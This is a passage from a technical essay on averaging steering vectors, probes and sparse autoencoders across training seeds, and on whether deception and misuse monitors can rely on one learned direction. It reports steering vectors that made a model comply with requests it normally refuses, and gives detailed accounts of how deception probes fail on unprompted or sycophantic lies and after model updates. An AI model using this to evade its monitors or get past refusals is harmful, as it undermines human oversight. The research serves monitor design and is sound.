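The days of the week give an example of directions spread evenly around a plane. If a model places the seven days on a circle, the steps from each day to the next add up to exactly zero, because the seventh step returns to the starting point. In practice, noise would leave a short mean vector instead of zero. Software that scales every direction to length 1 would turn that short vector into one that looks normal but points in a random direction.

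### Averages inside a single run

A difference of means is itself an average, so it can hide structure even when every run returns the same vector. Hiramatsu and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B with the difference between medical texts and general instructions, and had a language model name the main concept that steering added to each of 128 answers. The concepts included immune signalling, mouse models and, in one group of answers, fuel consumption in heavy traffic. Steering with a single SAE feature extracted from the individual differences gave more similar concepts, mostly treatments for one feature and mostly diseases for another.

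They measured consistency as the average cosine between text embeddings of the concept names. This average was higher for the extracted features than for the difference of means in seven of eight combinations of dataset, model and layer. In the eighth, the difference of means was unusually consistent because it mainly represented cyberattacks. Their control shows that part of the extracted features' advantage comes from filtering out unclear ones.

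An average can also contain parts that oppose each other. Steering with the difference between unsafe and safe answers did not increase compliance with harmful requests in three of four tests, perhaps because the refusal component of that difference cancelled the rest.

Hiramatsu's team also tried decomposing the differences with singular value decomposition, a standard way to find perpendicular axes like the eigenvectors above. Some of the axes made the models discuss climate change or neural networks, although the texts were medical. Eigenvalues can show that a mean obscures several dimensions, but the eigenvectors don't necessarily correspond to separate concepts.

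Within a run, a mean that is much shorter than its members is also a useful warning that the behaviour may be hard to steer. Braun divided the length of each individual difference by the length of their mean, and this ratio was visibly higher for behaviours that were hard to steer. The formula implies that, for many differences of equal length, a ratio of 2 corresponds to an average cosine of about 0.25 between them, and a ratio of 4 to about 0.06. When Braun instead divided by the average length of the individual differences, the distributions for easy and hard behaviours looked alike.

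### Averaging equivalent steering vectors

When steering vectors are equivalent because of a null space, their average is also equivalent to them, but it doesn't reveal a true direction. The equivalent vectors that Venkatesh and Kurapath describe all have the form v + n, where n is in the null space of the Jacobian J. Their average has the same form, because the average of their n components is still in the null space.

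In the three-entry example from earlier, J has rows (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), and the perpendicular vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, −1, 1) both change the logits by (1, 0). Their mean, (0.5, −0.5, 0.5), has the same effect even though its length is only 0.87, so scaling it up would steer too strongly.

As the number of runs grows, the mean converges to a vector that depends on the distribution of starting points, because gradient descent on this J never changes the null part of the starting vector. If the starts are random and centred on zero, their null parts cancel and the mean approaches (2/3, −1/3, 1/3), the shortest equivalent vector. If the starts are centred on (1, 1, −1), the mean approaches (5/3, 2/3, −2/3), which has the same steering effect but points 65 degrees away from the first vector. Both results are reproducible, but the choice between them is a matter of convention.

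Wang and colleagues trained five vectors for one function, each starting from a random vector of length 1, and the trained vectors had low cosine similarity with one another. If training added to those random vectors without changing them, averaging the five results would shrink the random part to a length of about 0.45. The mean would then point closer to what training added, but this would not show that the model itself uses that direction.

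Where the linear approximation fails, the mean of several directions can steer worse than any one of them. Suppose an output is the larger of two coordinates, both starting at 0. Adding (1, 0) or (0, 1) raises the output to 1, but adding their mean, (0.5, 0.5), raises it only to 0.5.

### The test on the code vectors

The 2024 experiment that found more than 800 perpendicular vectors for writing code also tested averages of them. On a request that Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat normally refuses, the individual vectors made the model write code about the topic. The mean of the first two sometimes produced code and sometimes a refusal. The mean of the first three made the model comply in ordinary prose. The mean of the first 20 had no visible effect, and the model refused.

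These averages were much shorter than the vectors that went into them. The mean of n perpendicular vectors of length 20 has a length of 20/√n, which is 14.1 for two vectors, 11.5 for three and 4.5 for 20. Individual code vectors had already failed when the experimenter shrank them to length 7. Multiplying each mean by √n restored its length to 20, and the rescaled means produced code again.

The rescaled means worked even though each member's contribution was too short to work alone. In a rescaled mean of 20 vectors, each member contributes a vector of length only 4.5. The members' effects must therefore combine in some way.

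A shared code direction would explain this, but it doesn't easily explain why the unscaled means failed. Averaging keeps the shared part at full size and makes the rest much smaller. If each vector pushes the activation by 0.7 along a true code direction, so does their mean. If only that push mattered, the mean of 20 should have worked as well as the individual vectors did.

The results would make more sense if the response depended on the squared length of the vector within a large subspace. An individual vector has length 20, so its squared length is 400, and it produces code. The mean of two vectors has a squared length of 200 and sometimes produces code. The mean of three has a squared length of 133 and doesn't, and the mean of 20 has a squared length of only 20. A single vector shrunk to length 7 has a squared length of 49 and fails, while any mean rescaled to length 20 is back at 400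 and works. This wouldn't explain why the original vector produced code at length 7, but perhaps the model responds more strongly along that vector.

Flipping the signs of half the vectors before averaging would help decide between these explanations. If the vectors are perpendicular, the flips don't change the length of the mean, so an effect that depends on squared length would remain. Pushes along a shared direction would mostly cancel.

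The evidence is informal because it consists of sampled outputs rather than measured success rates. Rescaling also worked less consistently for other behaviours. For example, averaging and rescaling vectors that made the model pose science problems sometimes produced a vector that made it comply with the harmful request instead.

### Averaging scores instead of vectors

Using several probes together and averaging their scores may sound safer than merging them into one direction, but for linear scores the two are identical. If probe i gives an activation h the score wᵢ·h + bᵢ, then

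(1/n) Σ (wᵢ·h + bᵢ) = w̄·h + b̄,

where w̄ and b̄ are the average weights and offset. An ensemble of 100 linear probes with averaged scores is one linear probe, and it has all the limitations of one.

Averaging the probes' outputs can give a different result from averaging their directions if a nonlinear step comes before the averaging. Suppose three probes score an activation 3, −1 and −1, where a positive score means the concept is present. The average score is 0.33, which classifies the concept as present, but a majority vote classifies it as absent. Converting the scores to probabilities gives 0.95, 0.27 and 0.27, which average just under 0.50, so the concept is narrowly classified as absent. Averaging TCAV scores also differs from averaging the CAVs, because each TCAV score is calculated by counting signs, which is a nonlinear step.

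Averaging raw scores also hides disagreement. Scores of 3, −1 and −1 have the same mean as three scores of 0.33, but the probes conflict only in the first case. Keeping the individual scores preserves this information and takes very little compute, since each score needs only one dot product.

### Averaging the reconstructions of sparse autoencoders

Averaging the dictionaries of two SAEs entry by entry makes no sense, because their features come in no particular order. In *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) instead average the reconstructed activations, a method they call naive bagging. Each reconstruction is a weighted sum of features, so the average of J reconstructions is a weighted sum of all the features in all J dictionaries, with every coefficient divided by J. This doesn't merge any features, so eight SAEs with 16,384 features each would become one dictionary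 with 131,072.

Averaging J independent runs on the same data gives an expected squared error of B + V/J, where V is the variance between seeds and B is the error that would remain after averaging infinitely many seeds. Gadgil and colleagues prove that the variance part shrinks this way. They tested averaging on three language models, with a different type of SAE for each, and compared it with two alternatives. One is boosting, in which each new SAE is trained to reconstruct what the earlier ones missed, and the reconstructions are added together. The other is a single SAE with as many features as the whole ensemble.

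| Variance explained | One SAE | Average of eight | Eight with boosting | One SAE, eight times as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU-1L | 87.5% | 89.5% | 96.1% | 94.6% |
| Pythia-160M | 90.6% | 92.9% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| Gemma 2-2B | 92.0% | 97.4% | 99.5% | 94.8% |

Fitting B + V/J to the errors for one SAE and for eight gives an estimate of how much of the error depends on the seed: about 77% for Gemma, but only 29% for Pythia and 18% for GELU-1L. Most of the error on the two smaller models is therefore common to all seeds, so adding more seeds would not remove it.

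Gadgil's team also reports that averaging makes SAEs more stable. Their stability score is the average, across features, of each feature's highest cosine similarity with any feature from other runs. It rose from 0.68 to 0.73 on Pythia and from 0.58 to 0.63 on Gemma. But the ensemble contains exactly the features of its members, so no individual feature became more reproducible. Each feature just had eight times as many possible matches. The higher score is better read as evidence that a pool of eight dictionaries covers more of the features another run will find.

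Keeping every feature helps when a task needs only the best one. On Gemma, a classifier that used the single most relevant feature to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews was 88% accurate with the ensemble and 80% with one SAE. Copies of the same feature become a problem when a task needs several different ones. On a smaller model, Pythia-70M, a classifier that used the five most relevant features to identify programming languages was 73% accurate with the ensemble and 81% with one SAE. The ensemble's top five may have been nearly the same feature from different runs.

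Copies also make it harder to remove a concept. If all eight SAEs have a feature for gender, deleting one copy removes only an eighth of the concept's contribution to the average. One benchmark deletes features for a chosen concept and checks whether this affects the probe for that concept more than probes for other concepts. The ensemble scored 0.016 on Pythia-160M, against 0.264 for a single SAE. A related test deletes 20 gender features from a classifier of professions. The ensemble did no better than a single SAE on any of four pairs of professions with Pythia-70M, but did better on all four with Pythia-160M.

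### Selecting features that recur

Gerasimov and colleagues avoid the copies by selecting features rather than averaging reconstructions. They go through the features of several SAEs in order and add each one to a pool unless its cosine similarity with a feature already there is at least 0.7. They then estimate how often each pooled feature reappears across the source SAEs, initialize a new SAE with the 16,384 most recurrent ones, and train it briefly on about 2 million tokens.

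The new SAE is the same size as an ordinary one and explains almost as much variance, but has far fewer unstable features. A modest number of source SAEs is enough to make most of its features stable. The table compares the new SAE with an ordinary TopK SAE on four tests, where higher scores are better.

| Test | Ordinary SAE | Recurring features |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying texts with one feature | 0.656 | 0.673 |
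| Quality of automatic explanations | 0.818 | 0.850 |
| Removing a misleading correlation | 0.269 | 0.258 |
| Removing one concept without affecting others | 0.107 | 0.090 |

These differences are small and vary in sign, so averaging mainly improves stability. Gerasimov and colleagues note that this doesn't show that a single training run could become as stable without worse reconstruction.

The pool also depends on the order of the features. Suppose three features lie in a plane at 0, 40 and 80 degrees. The middle one has a cosine of 0.77 with each of the others, which have a cosine of 0.17 with each other. If the middle feature comes first, only it enters the pool. Otherwise, only the two outer ones enter.

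Selecting for recurrence can also discard useful features. Paulo and Belrose's feature for country names in Supreme Court citations had a clear meaning but appeared in only one of two runs, so a dictionary of recurring features would probably leave it out. Like the shared part of a mean direction, a feature's recurrence can result from a bias in the training method.

### What to report beside a mean

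Anyone who publishes a mean direction should report the number of runs and what changed between them, since averaging over seeds can't remove an error that comes from using the same examples in every run. They should also report the mean's length before rescaling, relative to the typical length of the vectors averaged. For n unit vectors whose mean has length L, the average cosine between pairs is (nL² − 1)/(n − 1). For example, if the mean of ten unit vectors has length 0.44 before rescaling, their average cosine is about 0.1.

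The spread of the pairwise cosines matters as well as their average. The lowest cosine, or a plot of all of them, would reveal a cluster or a single run that went wrong. The first few eigenvalues show whether the runs vary around one direction or spread across a plane. For ten runs with one shared direction and an average cosine of 0.5, the second eigenvalue should be near 0.05, so a value of 0.3 would be a reason not to use the mean alone. Two runs are too few for this check, because all pairs of unit vectors with the same cosine have the same eigenvalues.

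The mean also needs to be compared with the individual runs, and with a single run trained on all their data, on examples that none of the runs used. For steering, the test should cover several vector lengths, because rescaling changes the strength of the shared part. With ten runs and c = 0.1, the unscaled mean has the same component along the shared direction as one run, 0.32. Rescaling the mean to length 1 raises that component to 0.73, so it could appear to be a better direction partly because it steers more strongly. Scaling each vector to have the same effect on the target behaviour, and then measuring the damage to unrelated answers, would show whether the direction itself has improved.

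## Can a monitor rely on one direction?

A probe that flags deception or misuse can use any direction that yields correct classifications. If two probes catch the same attacks and raise the same false alarms, a company can deploy either. Likewise, a steering vector meant to suppress a trait only has to reduce it on new prompts without making other answers worse. Citing an SAE feature as evidence of what a model represents requires more, because a feature that disappears when the SAE is trained with another seed may reflect the SAE rather than the model. Such a claim needs a direction that recurs across seeds, or wording that doesn't depend on any single direction.

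A monitor can therefore work even when its direction is not identifiable, as long as it classifies inputs correctly, including inputs unlike those in its test set.

### One hundred seeds for each Gemini probe

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect prompts that ask Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes Google has deployed on Gemini. They trained each design with 100 seeds and kept the seed with the lowest loss on validation data. Every training step used the whole training set, so the seeds changed the starting weights but not the data order.

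The loss is a weighted average of error rates, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. The test data differ from the training data on purpose. For example, they include prompts of around 900,000 tokens, but the probes below were trained without long prompts.

The simplest design is a linear probe that averages its scores over all the tokens in a prompt. Another version uses the highest value of a running average instead. An attention probe is a small network that also learns how much each token should count. Its rolling version does this within ten-token windows and uses the highest-scoring window, while MultiMax uses the highest-scoring single tokens. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that writes and tests programs, produced another design. The table gives the test loss for six of the ten designs.

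| Design | Median seed | Seed chosen on validation data | Best seed on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling attention | 0.027 | 0.026 | 0.022 |
| AlphaEvolve | 0.029 | 0.025 | 0.017 |
| Attention | 0.038 | 0.035 | 0.018 |
| MultiMax | 0.076 | 0.054 | 0.029 |
| Linear, average | 0.064 | 0.062 | 0.061 |
| Linear, highest running average | 0.084 | 0.086 | 0.047 |

Choosing the seed on validation data lowered the test loss by 0.008 on average across all ten designs. The median gain was only 0.003, because most of the average came from two MultiMax designs. Changing the architecture, from the median linear probe that averages its scores to the median rolling attention probe, lowered the loss by 0.037, more than ten times the median gain from choosing a seed.

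Picking the seed with the lowest test loss would have lowered the loss by about 0.021 on average. Some of that gain is luck, since it comes from taking the lowest of 100 losses. But it also suggests that the validation data were a poor guide to which seeds would work well on the new kinds of prompt.

The designs that vary most between seeds tend to rely on the highest score in a prompt. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, one token with a wrongly high score can set off an alarm, so a small difference between seeds can change the verdict. The two linear designs, for example, share a training method and differ only in how they combine token scores. Averaging the scores gives nearly identical results across seeds, while taking the maximum gives more varied results.

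A monitor also needs more than stability across seeds. For the linear probe that averages its scores, the best of 100 seeds was only 0.003 better than the median, yet the chosen seed missed 99% of the attacks in long prompts. The rolling attention probe missed 3%. Averaging the scores dilutes a short harmful request in a long prompt, whichever seed is chosen.

Kramár and colleagues repeated the comparison on public datasets with Gemma-2 9B. They measured AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Picking the best seed raised AUROC by 0.011 on average, while the best design beat the linear probe by 0.109. The second figure overstates the benefit of architecture because the training settings suited much larger probes. An ordinary logistic regression from earlier work had a median AUROC of 0.944, compared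 with 0.975 for the best designs. Against that baseline, architecture adds about 0.03, or three times as much as picking the best seed. The linear probe also gained the most from seed selection, as we'd expect if its training had stopped before reaching the optimum. The same problem may have inflated the gap on Gemini.

### The training prompt matters more than the layer

The choice of training examples can matter much more than the seed. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 deception probes on Gemma 2 9B. The training data were factual statements that followed one of two system prompts, which are instructions placed before a conversation. One prompt told the model to be honest and the other told it to deceive. Each probe was a logistic classifier trained to identify from the activations which prompt the model had received.

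They varied the pair of prompts, the factual statements, the layer and the choice of tokens, then calculated how much of the variance in performance each choice explained. They repeated the analysis on Llama 3.3 70B.

| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Pair of prompts | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Factual statements | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

These percentages depend on how widely the researchers varied each choice. They generated 57 pairs of prompts but tried only three layers of Gemma, so the table doesn't show that the layer is unimportant in general. They did not vary the seed, which makes no difference to a fully trained logistic probe with an L2 penalty.

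The choice of prompts could determine whether a probe worked at all. One test used answers from the honesty benchmark MASK, in which models may lie under pressure. The probe with the standard prompts had an AUROC of 0.374, so it tended to score honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Prompts about lying under pressure raised the AUROC to 0.697. Retraining the standard probe to its optimum with 100 different seeds would have given 0.374 every time.

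Agreement across seeds shows only that the data and the training method lead to the same result each time, not that a probe tracks the intended concept. If honest examples always come with one kind of instruction and deceptive examples with another, the probes from every seed can learn to recognise the instruction instead of deception.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, found confounds of this kind in practice. They took eight earlier probes for truth, lies or deception and built three tests that separate truth from something that usually goes with it. In one, the model has to answer a sum in square brackets, and the candidate answers to 7 + 6 are "(13)", which is true but breaks the instruction, and "[11]", which is false but follows it. The other two tests separate truth from how likely the model is to give an answer, and from what a role-played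 character believes. Every one of the eight probes failed at least one test.

The same team trained a new linear probe on elementary facts, including true answers that broke an instruction. This probe passed all three tests. The improvement came from using different training data, and adding more seeds would not have changed the data.

### Equal accuracy, different verdicts

Two probes can be equally accurate on a test set and still disagree on many other inputs. Suppose an activation has two entries. The first is high when the model is lying, and the second is high when the prompt contains an instruction to deceive. In the test set, the model lies exactly when the prompt contains that instruction. Activations for lies are centred on (1, 1) and those for honest answers on (−1, −1), with independent noise of standard deviation 0.5 in each entry.

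Probe A has weights (1, 0), probe B has weights (0, 1), and both flag an answer if its score is above zero. The cosine between their weights is 0, but each probe is right 97.7% of the time, and their outputs differ on only 4.5% of the test examples.

Suppose the model lies without being asked to, so its activations centre on (1, −1). Probe A catches 97.7% of these lies, probe B catches 2.3%, and the two disagree on 95.5%. If the prompt asks for deception but the model answers honestly, the activations centre on (−1, 1), and probe B raises a false alarm almost every time. The average of the two probes is 99.8% accurate on the test set, better than either probe alone, but it catches only half of the unprompted lies.

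Machine-learning researchers call this problem underspecification. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) defines it by the number of models that fit the available data equally well but make different predictions on other data. Training with a new seed can be enough to produce a different one of these models. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports that changing only the seed produced image classifiers with substantially different accuracy on corrupted images.

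Probes can agree even when their cosine is low. Suppose the activation has a third entry that is always zero on the inputs the monitor sees. Probes with weights (1, 0, 3) and (1, 0, −3) then give identical scores, although their cosine is −0.8. Their scores would differ only if an unusual input made the third entry nonzero.

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) report low cosine similarity between toxicity probes trained on separate samples of 500 examples each. Low cosine similarity alone doesn't show whether the probes use different cues, like A and B, or differ mainly along directions where the activations hardly vary.

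### Rounding errors during use

Even a single probe can classify the same prompt in two different ways. This happens because computers round their calculations, and the rounding depends on the number format and on how many prompts the server processes together. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measured the effect with 768 sentiment and spam probes on three language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

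Changing the format or batch size flipped 0.076% of verdicts from probes that read the end of the prompt and 2.76% from probes that read the twentieth token of the model's answer. Most of the flips at the twentieth token occurred because the model had written something different. When two words are almost equally likely, a rounding error can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer follows from that word. Where the recorded tokens matched, 0.15% of verdicts flipped at the twentieth token, compared with 12.9% where they differed.

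Accuracy changed by only 0.31 percentage points at the twentieth token, because predictions that flipped from wrong to right nearly cancelled those that flipped from right to wrong. Khatri therefore recommends reporting how often two runs agree on individual examples.

The same advice applies to seeds. Two probes that are each 95% accurate on a yes-or-no question could disagree on as many as 10% of examples, or on none. Khatri trained each probe only once, so we can't estimate from the study how many verdicts a new training seed would flip. The tasks were also fairly easy, and a safety probe with a strict threshold may have more inputs close to its boundary, so a new seed may flip more of its verdicts.

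### Disagreement as a warning

Running several probes and tracking how often they disagree could reveal inputs unlike the test set. In the two-entry example, the disagreement rate would jump from 4.5% on familiar inputs to 95.5% on unprompted lies. Noticing the jump requires no labels, but someone would still have to find out which probe was right.

One option is to send difficult cases to a more expensive monitor. Kramár and colleagues do this with a single probe, sending prompts with middling scores to a language model. When they sent 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the error rate was lower than with either the probe or the language model alone, although the error bars were wide. A team with several probes could do the same with prompts on which its probes disagree.

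The main objection is that linear probes trained on the same data may fail together. If probe A had also learned to rely on the request to deceive, both probes would miss the unprompted lies and still agree with each other. Wehner and Fritz used probes from separate samples together but found little practical benefit from the diversity. Their experiments were small and used a single seed.

Varying the training prompts should help more than varying the seed, but it doesn't guarantee independent errors either. Natarajan and colleagues compared the scores of probes trained with different prompts. Six probes, including those for evasion, forgery and white lies, had an average correlation of 0.85. Another six, including those for concealment and overt lies, averaged 0.53. Combining probes from different groups makes disagreement more likely, but agreement is still weak evidence that an answer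 is honest, because the probes may share a confound.

### Checks in order of cost

The easiest check is to repeat the training. Since a new seed may not change a logistic probe, the repeats should also redraw the examples on both sides of the contrast. A useful measure is how many individual verdicts change between runs, especially near the threshold the monitor will use. If many change, the reported accuracy depends partly on luck.

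Comparing scores as well as angles takes little extra work. For probes with weights u and v, the covariance-weighted cosine is

uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu · vᵀΣv),

where Σ is the covariance of the activations on the inputs of interest. This is simply the correlation between the two probes' scores on those inputs. For probes A and B it is 0.8 on the test set, although their ordinary cosine is 0. On an even mixture of unprompted lies and honest answers to requests for deception, it is −0.8. The measure therefore has to use data that resemble the monitor's real inputs.

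The weighted cosine can also explain why a probe fails on new data. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) compared probes trained on one dataset with reference probes trained on another. In every setting tested, the weighted cosine between the two probes accounted for over 93% of the variation in how well the first probe worked on the second dataset. The ordinary cosine accounted for as little as 6%. When the reference was instead a difference of means, the weighted cosine accounted for 79%. Training a reference probe requires labelled examples from the new dataset, and anyone who has those can test the original probe directly.

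Such direct tests take more work because someone has to collect and label unfamiliar examples, but they are the most important check for a monitor. The original probe with the standard deception prompts did very well at first. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill et al. (2025) reported AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 and caught 95–99% of deceptive responses with a threshold that flagged 1% of unrelated chats. They still judged this performance insufficient for a robust defence.

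Later tests support that caution. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) found that probes for true and false statements were nearly perfect on the kind of data they were trained on. Their AUROC was only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which a model changes its answer to match the user's opinion. A probe trained on all the kinds of data together worked well on all of them. More elaborate detectors have a similar weakness. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on unfamiliar kinds of lies, fine-tuned language models barely beat models that had only received instructions.

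A team also has to repeat its tests when the underlying model changes. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, kept probes and thresholds fixed across 16 updates of public language models. Each threshold flagged about 1% of harmless prompts before the update. This false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and rose to 15.12% in the worst case. AUROC changed by no more than 0.006 in any of them, because an update can shift every score without changing their order. Resetting the threshold using stored harmless prompts brought the false-alarm rate back to its target without new labels.

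Comparing causal effects requires changing the model's activations and running the later layers again. A monitor can do without this check because it only has to read the concept, which can work even when steering fails. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), probes could detect hallucinations, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact, in seven language models, but steering did not correct them in any of the models.

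A causal check is essential for a steering vector or a claim about what the model uses. The truth directions in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* ranked differently for detection and steering. The direction that worked across all kinds of truth was good for detection, but steering with it made answers slightly worse, while steering with directions specific to one kind improved them. A matched SAE feature also needs a causal check, since many of the strong matches in Li's ablation test had different effects.

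If single directions are still unstable, a researcher can make the claim about a subspace instead. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) repeatedly trained a probe to detect deceptive arguments, removing each probe's direction from the activations before training the next. They found about 20 directions that encoded deception in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 in two larger models. Calling any one of them "the deception direction" would be misleading, and removing only one would leave much of the information about deception in the activations.

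A claim about the subspace needs its own evidence. As with unstable SAE features, the best test is to remove each run's estimate of the subspace and compare the effects. Researchers should also report how many dimensions the subspace has and whether the estimates overlap more than random subspaces of the same size. Even then, if deception can be read from 100 directions, the model may not use all of them, because some may only carry information that happens to accompany deception in the dataset.
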